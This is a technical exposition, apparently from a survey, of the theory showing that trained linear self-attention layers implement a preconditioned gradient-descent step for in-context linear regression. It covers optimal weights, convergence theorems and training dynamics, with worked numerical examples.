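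But an LSA layer could not have learned such a method. Henry and colleagues note that the output of linear attention is homogeneous of degree three in its tokens. Doubling the inputs also doubles the outputs wᵀx_i, so the whole prompt doubles and every LSA layer's prediction grows eightfold. Two layers that agree on the original prompts must therefore agree on the enlarged ones, apart from small differences that also grow eightfold. For single LSA layers, agreement on enlarged prompts adds little to agreement on ordinary ones, although it would be informative for softmax layers.

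Multiplying the task vectors by α is a better test because it changes only the outputs in the prompt, and the four terms of the prediction do not all scale the same way. The gradient term grows in proportion to α, the term with c and b grows in proportion to α², and the term with v and B does not change. An unwanted b that was too small to notice at α = 1 would become more visible as α increased.

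The researchers also applied the trained layer repeatedly, feeding its output tokens back in as input, although they had trained it for only one application. When they multiplied each update of both the trained layer and gradient descent by a damping factor of 0.75, the two losses decreased identically.

The damping is there because repeated gradient steps can diverge without it. Each step multiplies the remaining error in w by I − ηXXᵀ, where X has the inputs x_i as its columns. Repeating the step converges only if η times the largest eigenvalue of XXᵀ is below 2. A standard estimate for large random matrices puts that eigenvalue near σ²(√n + √d)², which is 40σ² here, and multiplying by the best η gives 2.02. In small matrices, the largest eigenvalue varies around this estimate and tends to fall below it, so undamped repetition would converge on many prompts and diverge on others. Damping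 lowers the estimated product to about 1.5.

Applying the layer repeatedly also uses weight entries that the one-layer loss never constrained. If the first ten rows of W_PV were large, the first application would change the inputs x_i, and the second would work on a different regression problem. The last column of W_KQ also affects the result from the second application on, because the query's last slot is no longer zero. The layer passes this test partly because these entries stayed small. A layer with large initial values in them could make the same one-step predictions but fail the test.

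### Training on a fixed set of tasks

A 5,000-step run with a new batch at every step uses about ten million tasks. Von Oswald and colleagues also trained single layers on fixed sets of 128, 512, 2,048 and 8,192 tasks, with repeated passes through each set.

The paper's appendix describes the results with two different emphases. The running text emphasizes that the trained weights align well with the construction even when there are very few training tasks, and attributes this to the LSA layer's strong tendency towards gradient descent. The caption of the corresponding plots emphasizes that the alignment fails when there are too few tasks.

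The number of parameters suggests why both descriptions are reasonable. Each task provides one query and so one training target, while the block B alone has 100 entries. With 128 tasks, the layer has barely more targets than entries to fit, so it can reduce its training loss by fitting chance features of those tasks. Suppose v and b stay at zero, training reaches the minimum, and the errors of the best gradient step behave like independent Gaussian noise. By the usual formula for linear regression with Gaussian inputs, the loss on new tasks would then exceed its optimum by about 370% with 128 tasks, 24% with 512, 5% with 2,048 and 1% with 8,192. The assumptions are crude, but these estimates put the failure at the small end of the range. Even a few thousand tasks is very few compared with ten million.

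*Spin glass model of in-context learning* (2024) also uses the ratio of tasks to squared input dimension, in a comparison of linear attention layers with a merged key-query matrix and layers with separate key and query matrices. When the ratio is high, both kinds reach a similar diagonal structure, the optimal solution, and perform about equally well. When it is below 1, the layers with separate matrices end with lower errors on new tasks. For ten-dimensional inputs, 128 tasks give a ratio of 1.28, just above 1. Whether a layer stores W_KQ as one matrix or two can thus affect where training ends when data are scarce, even though both kinds of layer can represent the same merged matrices.

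### The same step in a recurrent network

The recurrent networks from the previous section learn the gradient step with weights that look nothing like the attention construction. The networks in *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* update a hidden state with each token. A gate first multiplies two linear functions of the token. Each hidden neuron then multiplies its previous value by a learned constant λ and adds the gate's output. A second gate multiplies pairs of linear functions of the state to produce the network's output.

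Such a network can reproduce any LSA layer. The first gate computes products of keys and values, and neurons with λ = 1 add them up over the prompt. Neurons with λ = 0 keep only the current token, so they hold the query vector. The second gate multiplies these sums by the query. For tokens of length d, this direct design needs d² + d hidden neurons.

The researchers trained the networks on prompts with twelve pairs, three-dimensional inputs and three-dimensional outputs, so the tokens had length 6. The trained network reached a loss of 0.0945, against 0.0947 for one optimal gradient step. The researchers could not match its weights to the construction one by one because, for example, the rows of the gates can change order, and one can multiply a row in one half of a gate by a constant and divide the corresponding row in the other half by it. The paper calls exact recovery of the weights "nearly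 impossible".

The trained network and the construction were compared as polynomials. The network only adds and multiplies, so its response to a single token is a polynomial of degree at most four in the token's entries, and every coefficient can be computed. For the first output, a gradient step gives η(x_1² + x_2² + x_3²)y_1, where subscripts denote coordinates. The best η is 1/(12 + 3 − 1/5), or 0.0676. The trained network's coefficients for these three terms were 0.0681, 0.0682 and 0.0682, averaged over four seeds. Its other coefficients together had a norm of 0.0064. This comparison doesn't depend on how the network arranges its weights and, unlike a comparison of losses, it also covers inputs outside the training range.

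The network needed far fewer hidden neurons than the direct design, which would use 42 for tokens of length 6. Gradient descent requires only the nine products of three input coordinates with three output coordinates, plus the three coordinates of the query, so a compressed design needs 12 neurons. When the researchers varied the number of hidden neurons, the network's loss reached that of gradient descent at around 12.

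In another experiment, a recurrent network with 100 hidden neurons learned to imitate an LSA layer with random weights and tokens of length 4. The researchers could remove 86 of the neurons without changing the network's function. Training had thus found a design with 14 neurons, fewer than the 20 in the direct design. The saving comes from the freedom to change keys and queries together. If W_V is invertible, one can set W_K equal to W_V and adjust W_Q so that the attention layer's output stays the same. The matrix of summed key-value products is then symmetric, so the network can store 10 numbers instead of 16, along with the 4 coordinates of the query.

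One algorithm can therefore have several weight forms, and a trained network that doesn't resemble the attention construction may still perform the same gradient step. On other tasks, a network that seems to match linear attention may use a different algorithm. In associative recall, for example, a network has to return the item that appeared with a given cue earlier in the sequence. The main text of *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* calls the recurrent networks' solution similar to that of linear attention, but its appendix describes a different one. For each possible answer, the network stores a number that identifies the matching cue, then picks the answer whose stored number is closest to the current cue's number. This takes far fewer neurons than linear attention's solution would.

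## The weights that minimise the training loss

The experiment by von Oswald and colleagues used inputs that need no preconditioning. For a single layer with Gaussian inputs, the weights that minimise the training loss can be calculated exactly for any covariance Λ.

### Deriving the best preconditioner

Take first the layers with v = 0 and b = 0, which perform one preconditioned gradient step from zero. Their prediction is x_queryᵀASw, and the correct answer is x_queryᵀw. With w drawn from N(0, I) and the query from N(0, Λ), the expected squared error (twice the loss L of the first section) is

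MSE(A) = E[(x_queryᵀ(AS − I)w)²] = tr(Λ E[(AS − I)(AS − I)ᵀ])

Multiplying out and using E[S] = Λ gives

MSE(A) = tr Λ − 2 tr(ΛAΛ) + tr(ΛA E[S²] Aᵀ)

This is a quadratic function of A, and it has a single minimum if Λ is invertible. Setting its derivative to zero gives A E[S²] = E[S], so

A = E[S] E[S²]⁻¹

The matrix S² is an average of n² products x_i x_iᵀ x_j x_jᵀ. The n(n − 1) products of two different examples each have expectation Λ². The n products of an example with itself involve fourth moments, and for Gaussian inputs each has expectation 2Λ² + (tr Λ)Λ. Adding these up gives

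E[S²] = (1 + 1/n)Λ² + (tr Λ / n)Λ = ΛΓ, where Γ = (1 + 1/n)Λ + (tr Λ / n)I

All of these matrices commute, so the best preconditioner is A = Γ⁻¹. This is Theorem 1 of Ahn and colleagues. In the notation of the first section, their optimal weights are

```
W_PV = | 0  0 |        W_KQ = | Γ⁻¹  0 |
       | 0  1 |               | 0    0 |
```

up to the free factor s and a minus sign that their version of the layer takes out again at the end.

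### The two parts of Γ

With a long prompt, 1/n is negligible, so Γ is close to Λ. The preconditioner is then close to the inverse covariance Λ⁻¹, which recovered w in the first section's example.

With a short prompt, the term (tr Λ / n)I matters. Ahn and colleagues call it a regularizer and compare it to structural risk minimization, in which a learner restricts its model more when it has less data. There is no noise in the outputs here, so it may seem odd that any regularization is needed. The reason is that the coordinates of the inputs are correlated by chance in a finite sample. The i-th coordinate of Sw would ideally be λ_i w_i, where λ_i is the variance of the i-th input coordinate (taking Λ to be diagonal). Chance correlations mix in the other coefficients of w, and this adds variance:

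E[(Sw)_i²] = λ_i² + λ_i(λ_i + tr Λ)/n

To estimate w_i from (Sw)_i, the best multiplier is E[(Sw)_i w_i] / E[(Sw)_i²]. The numerator is λ_i, so the multiplier comes out as

1 / ((1 + 1/n)λ_i + tr Λ / n)

which is the i-th diagonal entry of Γ⁻¹. Without the extra variance it would be 1/λ_i. The multiplier can never exceed n / tr Λ, however small λ_i is, whereas 1/λ_i grows without limit. A layer that used Λ⁻¹ would greatly amplify the interference in directions where the inputs hardly vary.

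### A numerical example

Let the two input coordinates have variances 1 and 0.25, and let each prompt contain ten pairs. Then tr Λ = 1.25, and

Γ = 1.1 · diag(1, 0.25) + 0.125 · I = diag(1.225, 0.4)

so Γ⁻¹ is about diag(0.816, 2.5). Substituting A = Γ⁻¹ into the formula for the error gives

Σ λ_i(1 − λ_i/γ_i) = 1 · (1 − 0.816) + 0.25 · (1 − 0.625) ≈ 0.277

where γ_i is the i-th diagonal entry of Γ. Always predicting zero has an error of tr Λ = 1.25.

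For plain gradient descent, A = ηI and the error is 1.25 − 2.125η + 1.25η². The best step size is 0.85, which gives an error of about 0.347. Nearly all of the preconditioner's improvement on this comes from the second coordinate of the query, whose contribution to the error falls from 0.162 to 0.094. The first coordinate's contribution barely changes (from 0.185 to 0.184), because 0.85 is already close to the best multiplier for that coordinate.

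The same formulas give the errors for other prompt lengths:

| n | Diagonal of Γ⁻¹ | Error with A = Γ⁻¹ | Error with the best plain step | Error with A = Λ⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31, 0.57 | 0.907 | 0.914 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 0.82, 2.50 | 0.277 | 0.347 | 0.375 |
| 100 | 0.98, 3.77 | 0.036 | 0.164 | 0.038 |
| limit | 1, 4 | 0 | 0.138 | 0 |

With a single pair, a preconditioner barely helps, and the inverse covariance Λ⁻¹ has three times the error of predicting zero. Even with ten pairs, Λ⁻¹ does worse than a plain step, mostly because it is too large overall; scaling it to 0.77Λ⁻¹ reduces the error to 0.288. With 100 pairs, Λ⁻¹ is nearly optimal, while the plain step's error is approaching 0.138, the lowest it can reach with any amount of data.

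A trained layer's key-query block should therefore depend on the length of its training prompts as well as on Λ. In this example the ratio of the two diagonal entries is 1.9 for n = 1, 3.1 for n = 10 and 3.9 for n = 100. Someone who expected Λ⁻¹ and found a ratio of 3.1 might wrongly conclude that training had stopped early.

The loss does not constrain all entries of A equally. If a layer's preconditioner differs from Γ⁻¹ by a matrix D, its error exceeds the minimum by

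tr(Λ D ΛΓ Dᵀ) = Σ λ_i λ_j γ_j D_ij²

In the example with ten pairs, the coefficient of D_11² is 1.225 and that of D_22² is 0.025, so the loss is 49 times as sensitive to the first diagonal entry as to the second. A layer whose error is 1% above the minimum could have a second entry of 2.83 or 2.17 instead of 2.5, but its first entry could be off by at most 0.05. Trained weights can therefore differ most from the theory in the entries for low-variance directions without raising the loss much, and a heat map shows those entries as the largest.

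### Isotropic inputs

When Λ is the identity, tr Λ = d and Γ is the identity times 1 + (d + 1)/n. The best preconditioner is

A = n/(n + d + 1) · I

which is plain gradient descent with a specific step size. The hand-built weights of von Oswald and colleagues are therefore optimal for isotropic Gaussian inputs, up to the free factor s and provided that η has this value. *Context Collapse* obtains the same result from the known moments of the Wishart distribution, which is the distribution of the matrix Σ x_i x_iᵀ for Gaussian inputs. It also shows that the loss is strictly convex in A, so no other A does as well.

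The best step leaves a fraction (d + 1)/(n + d + 1) of the squared error. For n = d = 10 this is 11/21, or 52%, compared with 49% for the uniform inputs of the previous section. The whole difference comes from the products of an example with itself. If the coordinates are independent with variance 1 and mean fourth power κ, the best step size for the averaged loss is n/(n + d + κ − 2). For Gaussian coordinates κ is 3, so the denominator is n + d + 1. For uniform coordinates κ is 9/5, so the denominator is n + d − 1/5, as in *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention*. Switching between the two distributions changes only the step size, not the form of the weights.

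The free factor s allows a version of the optimum that resembles the hand-built weights even more closely. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (2026) restates the theorem of Ahn and colleagues with a key-query block whose eigenvalues are

(n + d + 1) / ((n + 1)λ_i + tr Λ)

The block is Γ⁻¹ multiplied by (n + d + 1)/n. For isotropic inputs, it is exactly the identity at every prompt length, and the projection-value product contains the step size. For other inputs, the block tends to Λ⁻¹ as the prompt grows.

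### Why the other entries can be zero

So far v and b have been zero by assumption. A layer with nonzero v or b can compute things that gradient descent does not, and one of these might have lowered the training loss. Mahankali and colleagues rule this out in their proof with a symmetry argument.

Suppose that every task vector w is exactly as likely as −w. Changing the sign of w changes the sign of every output in the prompt and of the correct answer. Of the four terms in the layer's prediction, the two that are linear in w change sign as well, and the other two stay the same. Write the prediction as p + q, where p changes sign with w and q does not. The error is then p − wᵀx_query + q. When one averages its square over w and −w, the product of q with the rest cancels, which leaves

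E[(p − wᵀx_query)²] + E[q²]

The terms in q can therefore only increase the loss. The same is true when the query attends to itself, because the additional term doesn't depend on w either.

The terms that change sign add up to x_queryᵀASw with A = cBᵀ + bvᵀ. This sum has the same form as before, so its error is at least that of A = Γ⁻¹. Setting v and b to zero and cB to Γ⁻¹ achieves this minimum and also makes q zero. These weights therefore minimise the training loss over all single LSA layers, including those whose predictions do not correspond to a gradient step.

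By the same argument, any layer with minimal loss must have q = 0 on every prompt and A = Γ⁻¹. The argument of the previous section then applies with Γ⁻¹ in place of ηI, so with two or more input dimensions, b and v must be zero and cB must equal Γ⁻¹. All optimal layers therefore have the same entries where those entries affect the prediction, apart from the factor s.

The argument holds only if the distribution of task vectors is symmetric around zero, so it fails if their mean is not zero. The derivation of Γ⁻¹ also requires every prompt to have the same input covariance.

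### What the two theorems prove

Ahn and colleagues prove that the weights above are a global minimizer of the loss. The difficulty is that the loss is not convex in the weights, because the prediction multiplies entries of W_PV by entries of W_KQ. Their proof works around this in three steps for diagonal Λ:

1. They split the loss into d parts, one for each coordinate of the query. Part j depends on the weights only through a (d + 1) × (d + 1) matrix X_j, the outer product of the last row of W_PV and the j-th column of W_KQ.
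2. Each part is convex in X_j if X_j can be any matrix, and they find a minimum by checking that the gradient is zero there.
3. They then show that one choice of W_PV and W_KQ produces all d of these minimizing matrices at once. No layer can do better, since each part of the loss is as low as it can be.

If the covariance is not diagonal, they rotate the inputs to make it diagonal. This rotation does not change the distribution N(0, I) of the task vectors.

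The theorem gives one minimizer but doesn't rule out others. In the proof, the authors mistakenly call the minimum of each part unique. The loss depends on X_j only through its inner product with a symmetric matrix, so adding an antisymmetric matrix to X_j doesn't change the loss. The theorem doesn't depend on uniqueness.

In their main theorem, Mahankali and colleagues assume isotropic Gaussian inputs and task vectors, and add Gaussian noise of variance σ² to the outputs. They prove that any weights that minimize the loss make the layer predict η Σ y_i x_iᵀx_query with one particular η. In the proof, they write the loss as a constant plus the expected squared distance between the ridge regression solution ŵ and the layer's implicit coefficient vector, which is the vector the layer multiplies the query by. They then replace ŵ with η Σ y_i x_i and show that this changes the expected squared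 distance only by a constant that doesn't depend on the weights. The new expected distance is zero if and only if the layer takes the gradient step.

The replacement works because of two symmetries. Sign changes remove the terms with an odd number of outputs, as above. Rotations leave the distribution of prompts unchanged, and this forces the matrices

E[(Σ y_i x_i)(Σ y_i x_i)ᵀ] and E[(Σ y_i x_i)ŵᵀ]

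to be multiples of the identity. A single number η is then enough to make the first equal to the second. Mahankali and colleagues leave η as a ratio of two expectations. For this distribution the ratio works out to 1/(n + d + 1 + σ²), which agrees with the step size above when σ² is zero and the errors are summed instead of averaged.

The theorem characterizes what an optimal layer computes. Mahankali and colleagues note that different optimal weights give the same predictor. In this setting, the optimal merged matrices can differ only in the factor s and in entries that have no effect, so the theorem also characterizes the merged weights up to these differences.

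Both theorems describe the global minimum of the loss over an unlimited supply of prompts. Neither establishes that training reaches this minimum, but Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient flow does so from suitable starting weights.

### Other task distributions and noise

The task vectors need not be isotropic. Let w have mean zero and covariance Ψ, and let the outputs contain independent noise of variance σ². The layer still works with the vector g = (1/n) Σ y_i x_i, and the best preconditioner is now A = E[w gᵀ] E[g gᵀ]⁻¹. The first expectation is ΨΛ. By the same fourth-moment calculation as before, the second is

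E[g gᵀ] = (1 + 1/n)ΛΨΛ + ((tr(ΨΛ) + σ²)/n)Λ

which gives

A = Ψ [(1 + 1/n)ΛΨ + ((tr(ΨΛ) + σ²)/n) I]⁻¹

With Ψ = I and σ² = 0 this is Γ⁻¹. If Ψ is invertible, one can rewrite the step as

w_1 = [(1 + 1/n)Λ + ((tr(ΨΛ) + σ²)/n) Ψ⁻¹]⁻¹ g

The best possible predictor has almost the same form. *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* (2023) shows that, with Gaussian noise, no function of the prompt has a lower expected error than the one that multiplies the query by the posterior mean of w, its average value given the pairs. For Gaussian task vectors the posterior mean is a generalized ridge regression solution:

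ŵ = [S + (σ²/n) Ψ⁻¹]⁻¹ g

The optimal layer differs from ridge regression in two places. It uses (1 + 1/n)Λ, which is the same for every prompt, instead of the prompt's own S. It also adds tr(ΨΛ) to the noise variance. This term is the mean square of the noiseless output wᵀx, so the outputs themselves in effect act as a source of noise.

On long prompts, the optimal layer has a larger error than ridge regression. With isotropic inputs and task vectors, the layer's error beyond the unavoidable noise in the query's output is d(d + 1 + σ²)/(n + d + 1 + σ²), which is about d(d + 1 + σ²)/n when n is large. For ridge regression it is about dσ²/n. With ten input dimensions and σ² = 1, the layer's error is about twelve times as large. Both errors go to zero as the prompt grows, so the two methods could look alike in a test on very long prompts.

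The general formula also reconciles two results that seem to disagree. For a single layer, Ahn and colleagues find the preconditioner Γ⁻¹, while a second theorem of Mahankali and colleagues gives Λ⁻¹ times a step size. Ahn and colleagues draw the task vectors from N(0, I), and Mahankali and colleagues draw them from N(0, Λ⁻¹). Substituting Ψ = Λ⁻¹ makes ΛΨ the identity and tr(ΨΛ) equal to d, so

A = n/(n + d + 1 + σ²) · Λ⁻¹

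This is exactly proportional to Λ⁻¹ for every prompt length. The regularizer remains, but it shrinks all directions by the same factor. The assumption Ψ = Λ⁻¹ describes an isotropic problem in different units. Measuring an input in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by 10,000 and divides the variance of its coefficient by the same factor, while the outputs stay the same. Mahankali and colleagues prove their theorem by undoing such a change of units and applying the isotropic result.

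For the example with variances 1 and 0.25 and ten pairs, the formula gives:

| Covariance Ψ of the task vectors | Noise σ² | Diagonal of the best A | Ratio of the entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| identity | 0 | 0.82, 2.50 | 3.1 |
| identity | 1 | 0.75, 2.00 | 2.7 |
| diag(1, 4), which is Λ⁻¹ | 0 | 0.77, 3.08 | 4.0 |
| diag(9, 1) | 0 | 0.83, 0.83 | 1.0 |

In the last row, the coefficient of the high-variance input is typically three times as large as that of the other input. The second coordinate of g then contains so much interference relative to its small coefficient that amplifying that coordinate no longer helps, and plain gradient descent is almost exactly optimal even though the inputs are not isotropic. A layer whose trained key-query block is a multiple of the identity may therefore still have been able to learn a preconditioner. Predicting the block requires knowing the prompt length,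 the noise level and the distributions of both the inputs and the task vectors.

### Nonlinear targets

Mahankali and colleagues also study training prompts whose outputs are not linear in the inputs. They let y_i = f(x_i) plus noise, with isotropic Gaussian inputs and a new random function f in every prompt. Rotating the inputs must not change the distribution of f, and f must be as likely as −f. Neural networks of any depth and width satisfy both conditions if the entries of their first and last layers are independent standard Gaussians.

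The optimal layer still predicts η Σ y_i x_iᵀx_query, one step of gradient descent on a linear regression loss, and only η depends on the family of functions. The proof is the earlier one with small changes. The symmetry under f → −f removes the terms with v and B and those with c and b. This leaves a preconditioned step, and the rotational symmetry makes its preconditioner a multiple of the identity. Mahankali and colleagues attribute the result to the architecture, which prevents the layer from using more complex structure in the outputs.

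However, the step can be of little use. Suppose f(x) is (θᵀx)² or −(θᵀx)², with equal probability and a random direction θ. This family satisfies both conditions, but a function with f(x) = f(−x) has no linear part, so the best linear prediction is zero. The optimal step size is therefore zero, and the layer predicts zero for every prompt. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which compute max(z, 0), is an intermediate case. Since max(z, 0) = z/2 + |z|/2, each unit has a linear part, z/2, which the layer can estimate from the pairs. The remaining |z|/2 acts as additional noise and lowers η.

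Finding the gradient descent construction in a trained layer therefore reveals little about the functions the layer was trained on. A layer trained on random neural networks and one trained on linear rules would both contain the construction, with different step sizes.

The reverse can happen when the attention itself is nonlinear. Ahn and colleagues analyse a layer that applies a ReLU to each score, which removes the examples whose score is negative. For isotropic inputs and task vectors, and with b fixed at zero, they find an optimal layer whose key-query block is again a multiple of the identity:

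1 / (½(n − 1)/n + (d + 2)/n) · I

For long prompts the multiple is about 2 instead of 1, to make up for the roughly half of the examples that the ReLU removes. The weights have the same pattern as the gradient descent construction, but the layer's coefficient vector depends on the query, because the ReLU removes different examples for different queries. Its predictions therefore do not come from a single linear model fitted to the prompt. They are also less accurate than the linear layer's. This layer leaves a fraction (2d + 3)/(n + 2d + 3) of the squared error, which is 70% for n = d = 10, compared with 52% for the linear layer.

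## Whether training reaches those weights

Because the loss is not convex in the weights, training could stop at a point other than the global minimum. Zhang and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.1 that this does not happen when a single layer with suitable starting weights is trained by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps. The weights θ then follow dθ/dt = −∇L, where L is the loss over an unlimited supply of prompts.

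### The convergence theorem

The theorem requires training to start from

```
W_PV(0) = | 0  0 |        W_KQ(0) = | σΘΘᵀ  0 |
          | 0  σ |                  | 0     0 |
```

Here σ is a positive number, the initial scale, and Θ is any d × d matrix for which ΘΘᵀ has Frobenius norm 1 and ΘΛ is not zero. A random start can have this form: one draws a matrix M with independent continuous entries and uses MMᵀ divided by its norm. The scale has to satisfy σ²√d · γ_max < 2, where γ_max is the largest eigenvalue of Γ. Gradient flow then converges to a global minimum with

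```
W_PV = g · | 0  0 |       W_KQ = (1/g) · | Γ⁻¹  0 |       g = [tr(Γ⁻²)]^(1/4)
           | 0  1 |                      | 0    0 |
```

In the previous section's example, with Λ = diag(1, 0.25) and n = 10, Γ⁻¹ is about diag(0.816, 2.5). The value entry c therefore tends to about 1.62 and the key-query block B to about diag(0.503, 1.542). Any σ below about 1.07 is small enough.

The proof first shows that v and b stay at zero, which leaves two coupled equations:

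dB/dt = cΛ² − c²ΓΛBΛ

dc/dt = tr(Λ²Bᵀ) − c · tr(ΓΛBΛBᵀ)

B stops changing only when cB = Γ⁻¹, where the loss is at its minimum, or when c = 0. The bound on σ ensures that the layer starts with a lower loss than a layer that always predicts zero, and gradient flow never raises the loss, so c cannot reach zero. Zhang and colleagues then prove that the squared length of the gradient is at least μ times the excess loss, for some constant μ > 0 (a Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality). The excess loss therefore shrinks at least as fast as e^(−μt).

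This guaranteed rate is very conservative. In the example, with σ = 0.1 and ΘΘᵀ proportional to the identity, μ is about 0.0002, which allows a time constant as long as about 5,000. The actual time constant of the excess loss near the minimum is about 4.

Zhang and colleagues left other initializations to future work. A different group, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), showed in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* that a layer with merged keys and queries and with v = b = 0 is equivalent to a two-layer linear network. The network's inputs are the products of each entry of (1/n) Σ y_i x_i with each entry of x_query. They pointed out that convergence proofs for deep linear networks therefore also apply to linear attention, including layers with several heads.

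They also find only two kinds of fixed points, where gradient flow can stop: layers that predict zero for every prompt, and the global minima. The first kind is unstable, so almost every start with v = b = 0 leads to a minimum. One exception, for isotropic inputs, is a start with c = σ and B = −(σ/√d)I, from which the weights shrink to zero and stay there. The theorem excludes this start because ΘΘᵀ has no negative eigenvalues.

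### How gradient flow fixes the free scale

The loss determines only the product cB, yet the theorem gives exact limits for c and B separately. The reason is that gradient flow conserves the difference between the squared norms of the two matrices. When v and b are zero, this means that

c² − ‖B‖_F²

stays constant during training. Multiplying W_PV by s and dividing W_KQ by s does not change the loss, so the gradient has no component in the direction of this rescaling, which is (c, −B) at s = 1. Training therefore never moves the weights in that direction, and c · dc/dt equals the inner product of B with dB/dt.

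Under the theorem's assumptions, both squared norms start at σ², so they stay equal. At the minimum, c = ‖B‖_F and cB = Γ⁻¹ give c² = ‖Γ⁻¹‖_F, which explains the fourth root.

How a trained layer divides the scale between its two matrices depends on its initial weights as well as on Γ. In the example, if c starts at 2 and B starts close to zero, the conserved difference is 4. The weights then end at c ≈ 2.30 and B ≈ diag(0.354, 1.086), whose product is the same as before. Even for isotropic inputs with n = d = 10, the theorem's limits are c ≈ 1.23 and B ≈ 0.39 · I, while the hand-built layer has B = I and the optimal step size 0.476 in the value entry. The scale correction of von Oswald and colleagues removes exactly this difference between the layers.

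They would need the correction even if they had started from balanced weights, because they trained with Adam, which rescales each entry of the gradient separately and so doesn't conserve the difference. Equal weight decay on both matrices shrinks the difference towards zero. Bai and Huang's model has a fixed value matrix, so the question does not arise there.

### Starts with nonzero v and b

In the theorem, v and b start at zero, and the sign symmetry of the previous section keeps them there. When v = b = 0, flipping the sign of w flips the sign of the prediction error but doesn't change the derivatives of the prediction with respect to v and b. The product of the error and each derivative therefore averages to zero over w and −w, so the gradient for v and b vanishes. Neither the theorem nor this symmetry shows that training would drive v and b to zero if they started elsewhere.

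When the initial weights are small, the loss falls, to leading order, by c · tr(BᵀΛ²) + vᵀΛ²b. The pair c and B therefore grows exponentially at the rate ‖Λ²‖_F, while v and b grow at most at the rate λ_1², where λ_1 is the largest input variance. With ten isotropic dimensions, these rates are about 3.2 and 1, so v and b grow about fourfold while c and B grow a hundredfold. Once c and B are close to their optimal values, small v and b only increase the loss, so they decay. This fits the near-zero entries that von Oswald and colleagues found, although they trained four separate matrices with Adam, which the calculation does not cover.

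In the two-dimensional example, the rates are 1.002 and 1, so v and b grow almost as fast as c and B. Training can then end away from the global minimum, for example with c and B at zero and v and b both pointing along the first coordinate, with v_1b_1 = 1/γ_1 ≈ 0.816. This layer computes its scores from the outputs and its values from the inputs, the reverse of the construction. Its prediction is a gradient step along the first coordinate only. The mean squared error is 0.434, compared with 0.277 at the global minimum.

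Expanding the loss to second order around this point shows that it is a local minimum, apart from the free scale. The layer can use the second coordinate only if c and B are nonzero. But combined with the existing v and b, they also produce the two terms that do not change sign with w, and those terms raise the loss more than using the second coordinate lowers it. Gradient flow that starts near this point therefore stays near it. Gradient flow also leads there from some arbitrarily small starts, namely those in which c and B are tiny compared with v and b.

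No theorem can therefore guarantee convergence from every starting point in this example. But the obstacle depends on the data. With 40 pairs per prompt instead of 10, the same point is a saddle, so some small change to the weights lowers the loss. The corresponding point is also a saddle for isotropic Gaussian inputs with n = d = 10, which is close to the setting of von Oswald and colleagues.

### Plateaus and sudden drops

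In some runs, von Oswald and colleagues saw the loss plateau and then drop suddenly, which is typical of training from small weights. The gradient for c is proportional to B and the gradient for B is proportional to c, so when both are small, both change slowly.

For isotropic inputs, Zhang, Singh and colleagues derive the whole course of training in the limit of very small initial weights. The layer performs a plain gradient step throughout, with a step size that grows over time:

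η(t) = e^(2√d·t) / [(1 + (d + 1)/n)(e^(2√d·t) − 1) + √d/σ²]

This is an S-shaped curve that ends at the optimal step size n/(n + d + 1). For n = d = 10, the rise from 10% to 90% of the final value takes about 0.69 units of time, however small the initial weights are. Each tenfold reduction of σ lengthens the plateau before the rise by about 0.73 units.

For a general covariance, the plateau lasts about ln(1/σ)/‖Λ²‖_F. During the plateau, B turns towards a multiple of Λ², and it rotates towards Γ⁻¹ only later. In the two-dimensional example, B's first diagonal entry is at first 16 times the second, but by the end it is only a third of it. A layer stopped early therefore favours high-variance directions even more than plain gradient descent does. For isotropic inputs, Λ² and Γ⁻¹ are both multiples of the identity, so the weights have the right pattern long before the loss falls.

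The length of the plateau depends more on the random seed when the matrices are not merged. The layer of von Oswald and colleagues multiplies four trained matrices, and when their weights start at a small scale σ, each matrix grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other three. The plateau's length is then roughly proportional to 1/σ² instead of ln(1/σ), so modest differences between seeds can change it greatly.

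A second attention head made training less dependent on the seed in their experiments. The merged case suggests that this is because, with a single head, the drop comes only after one particular combination of c and B has grown, and an unlucky seed starts that combination near zero. With two heads, only one needs to start away from zero. If the initial values are independent Gaussians, a given head starts within a tenth of a standard deviation of zero in about 8% of runs, and both heads do in about 0.6%.

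A layer with a second head still implements a single algorithm. Zhang, Singh and colleagues derive a conservation law for layers with several merged heads. When training starts from small weights, this law forces the heads' key-query matrices to be nearly parallel. Each head then contains roughly a multiple of the same matrix, and only the sum of these matrices, each weighted by its head's value entry, has to equal Γ⁻¹.

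### Separate keys and queries

Real attention layers store keys and queries in separate matrices. Zhang, Singh and colleagues first study heads whose keys and queries each have a single dimension. With v = b = 0, head i has a value entry c_i, a key vector k_i and a query vector q_i, and the prediction is

ŷ = Σ_i c_i (wᵀS k_i)(q_iᵀx_query)

With at least d heads, this layer can represent every preconditioner that a merged layer can, but it has far more fixed points. It has 2^d if weights that give the same predictions are counted as one fixed point. Each fixed point corresponds to a set of eigenvectors of Λ, which are the principal directions of the inputs, and there the layer handles the directions in the set optimally and ignores the others.

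From small random weights, training passes close to d + 1 of these fixed points, learning one direction at a time in order of decreasing variance. It starts near the point where all the layer's weights are zero. The key and query of one head then align with the highest-variance direction, e_1, and grow together with the head's value entry, and the loss drops. Another head then does the same for e_2, and so on. All the points training passes except the last are saddles, so the loss plateaus near each of them.

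For a head that has aligned with direction e_i, Zhang, Singh and colleagues reduce the dynamics to one equation:

dc_i/dt = λ_i²c_i² − λ_i²γ_i c_i⁵

The plateau before the drop lasts about 1/(λ_i²c_i), where c_i is the head's value entry when the plateau begins. The head stops growing when the cube of its value entry reaches 1/γ_i. In the two-dimensional example, a head on the second coordinate takes 16 times as long as one on the first if both start equally small. The mean squared error falls from 1.25 to 0.434 and then to 0.277.

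In their simulations with four heads, 31 pairs and input variances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the loss dropped four times. The plateaus were close to the predicted values of 1, 0.64, 0.38 and 0.21, before the final 0.14. The timing of the later drops varied more between seeds because it depends on the initial weights and all the training up to that point.

After training, merged and separate layers make the same predictions with different matrices. Zhang, Singh and colleagues show that training conserves the differences between c_i², ‖k_i‖² and ‖q_i‖² in each head, so all three remain nearly equal if the weights start small. In the example, the separate layer's value entries end at about 0.93 and 1.36, while the merged layer's single value entry ends at 1.62. Each head's key-query product has rank one and does not resemble the construction. Only the weighted sum of these products over heads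 can be compared with it, and that sum is Γ⁻¹, as in the merged layer.

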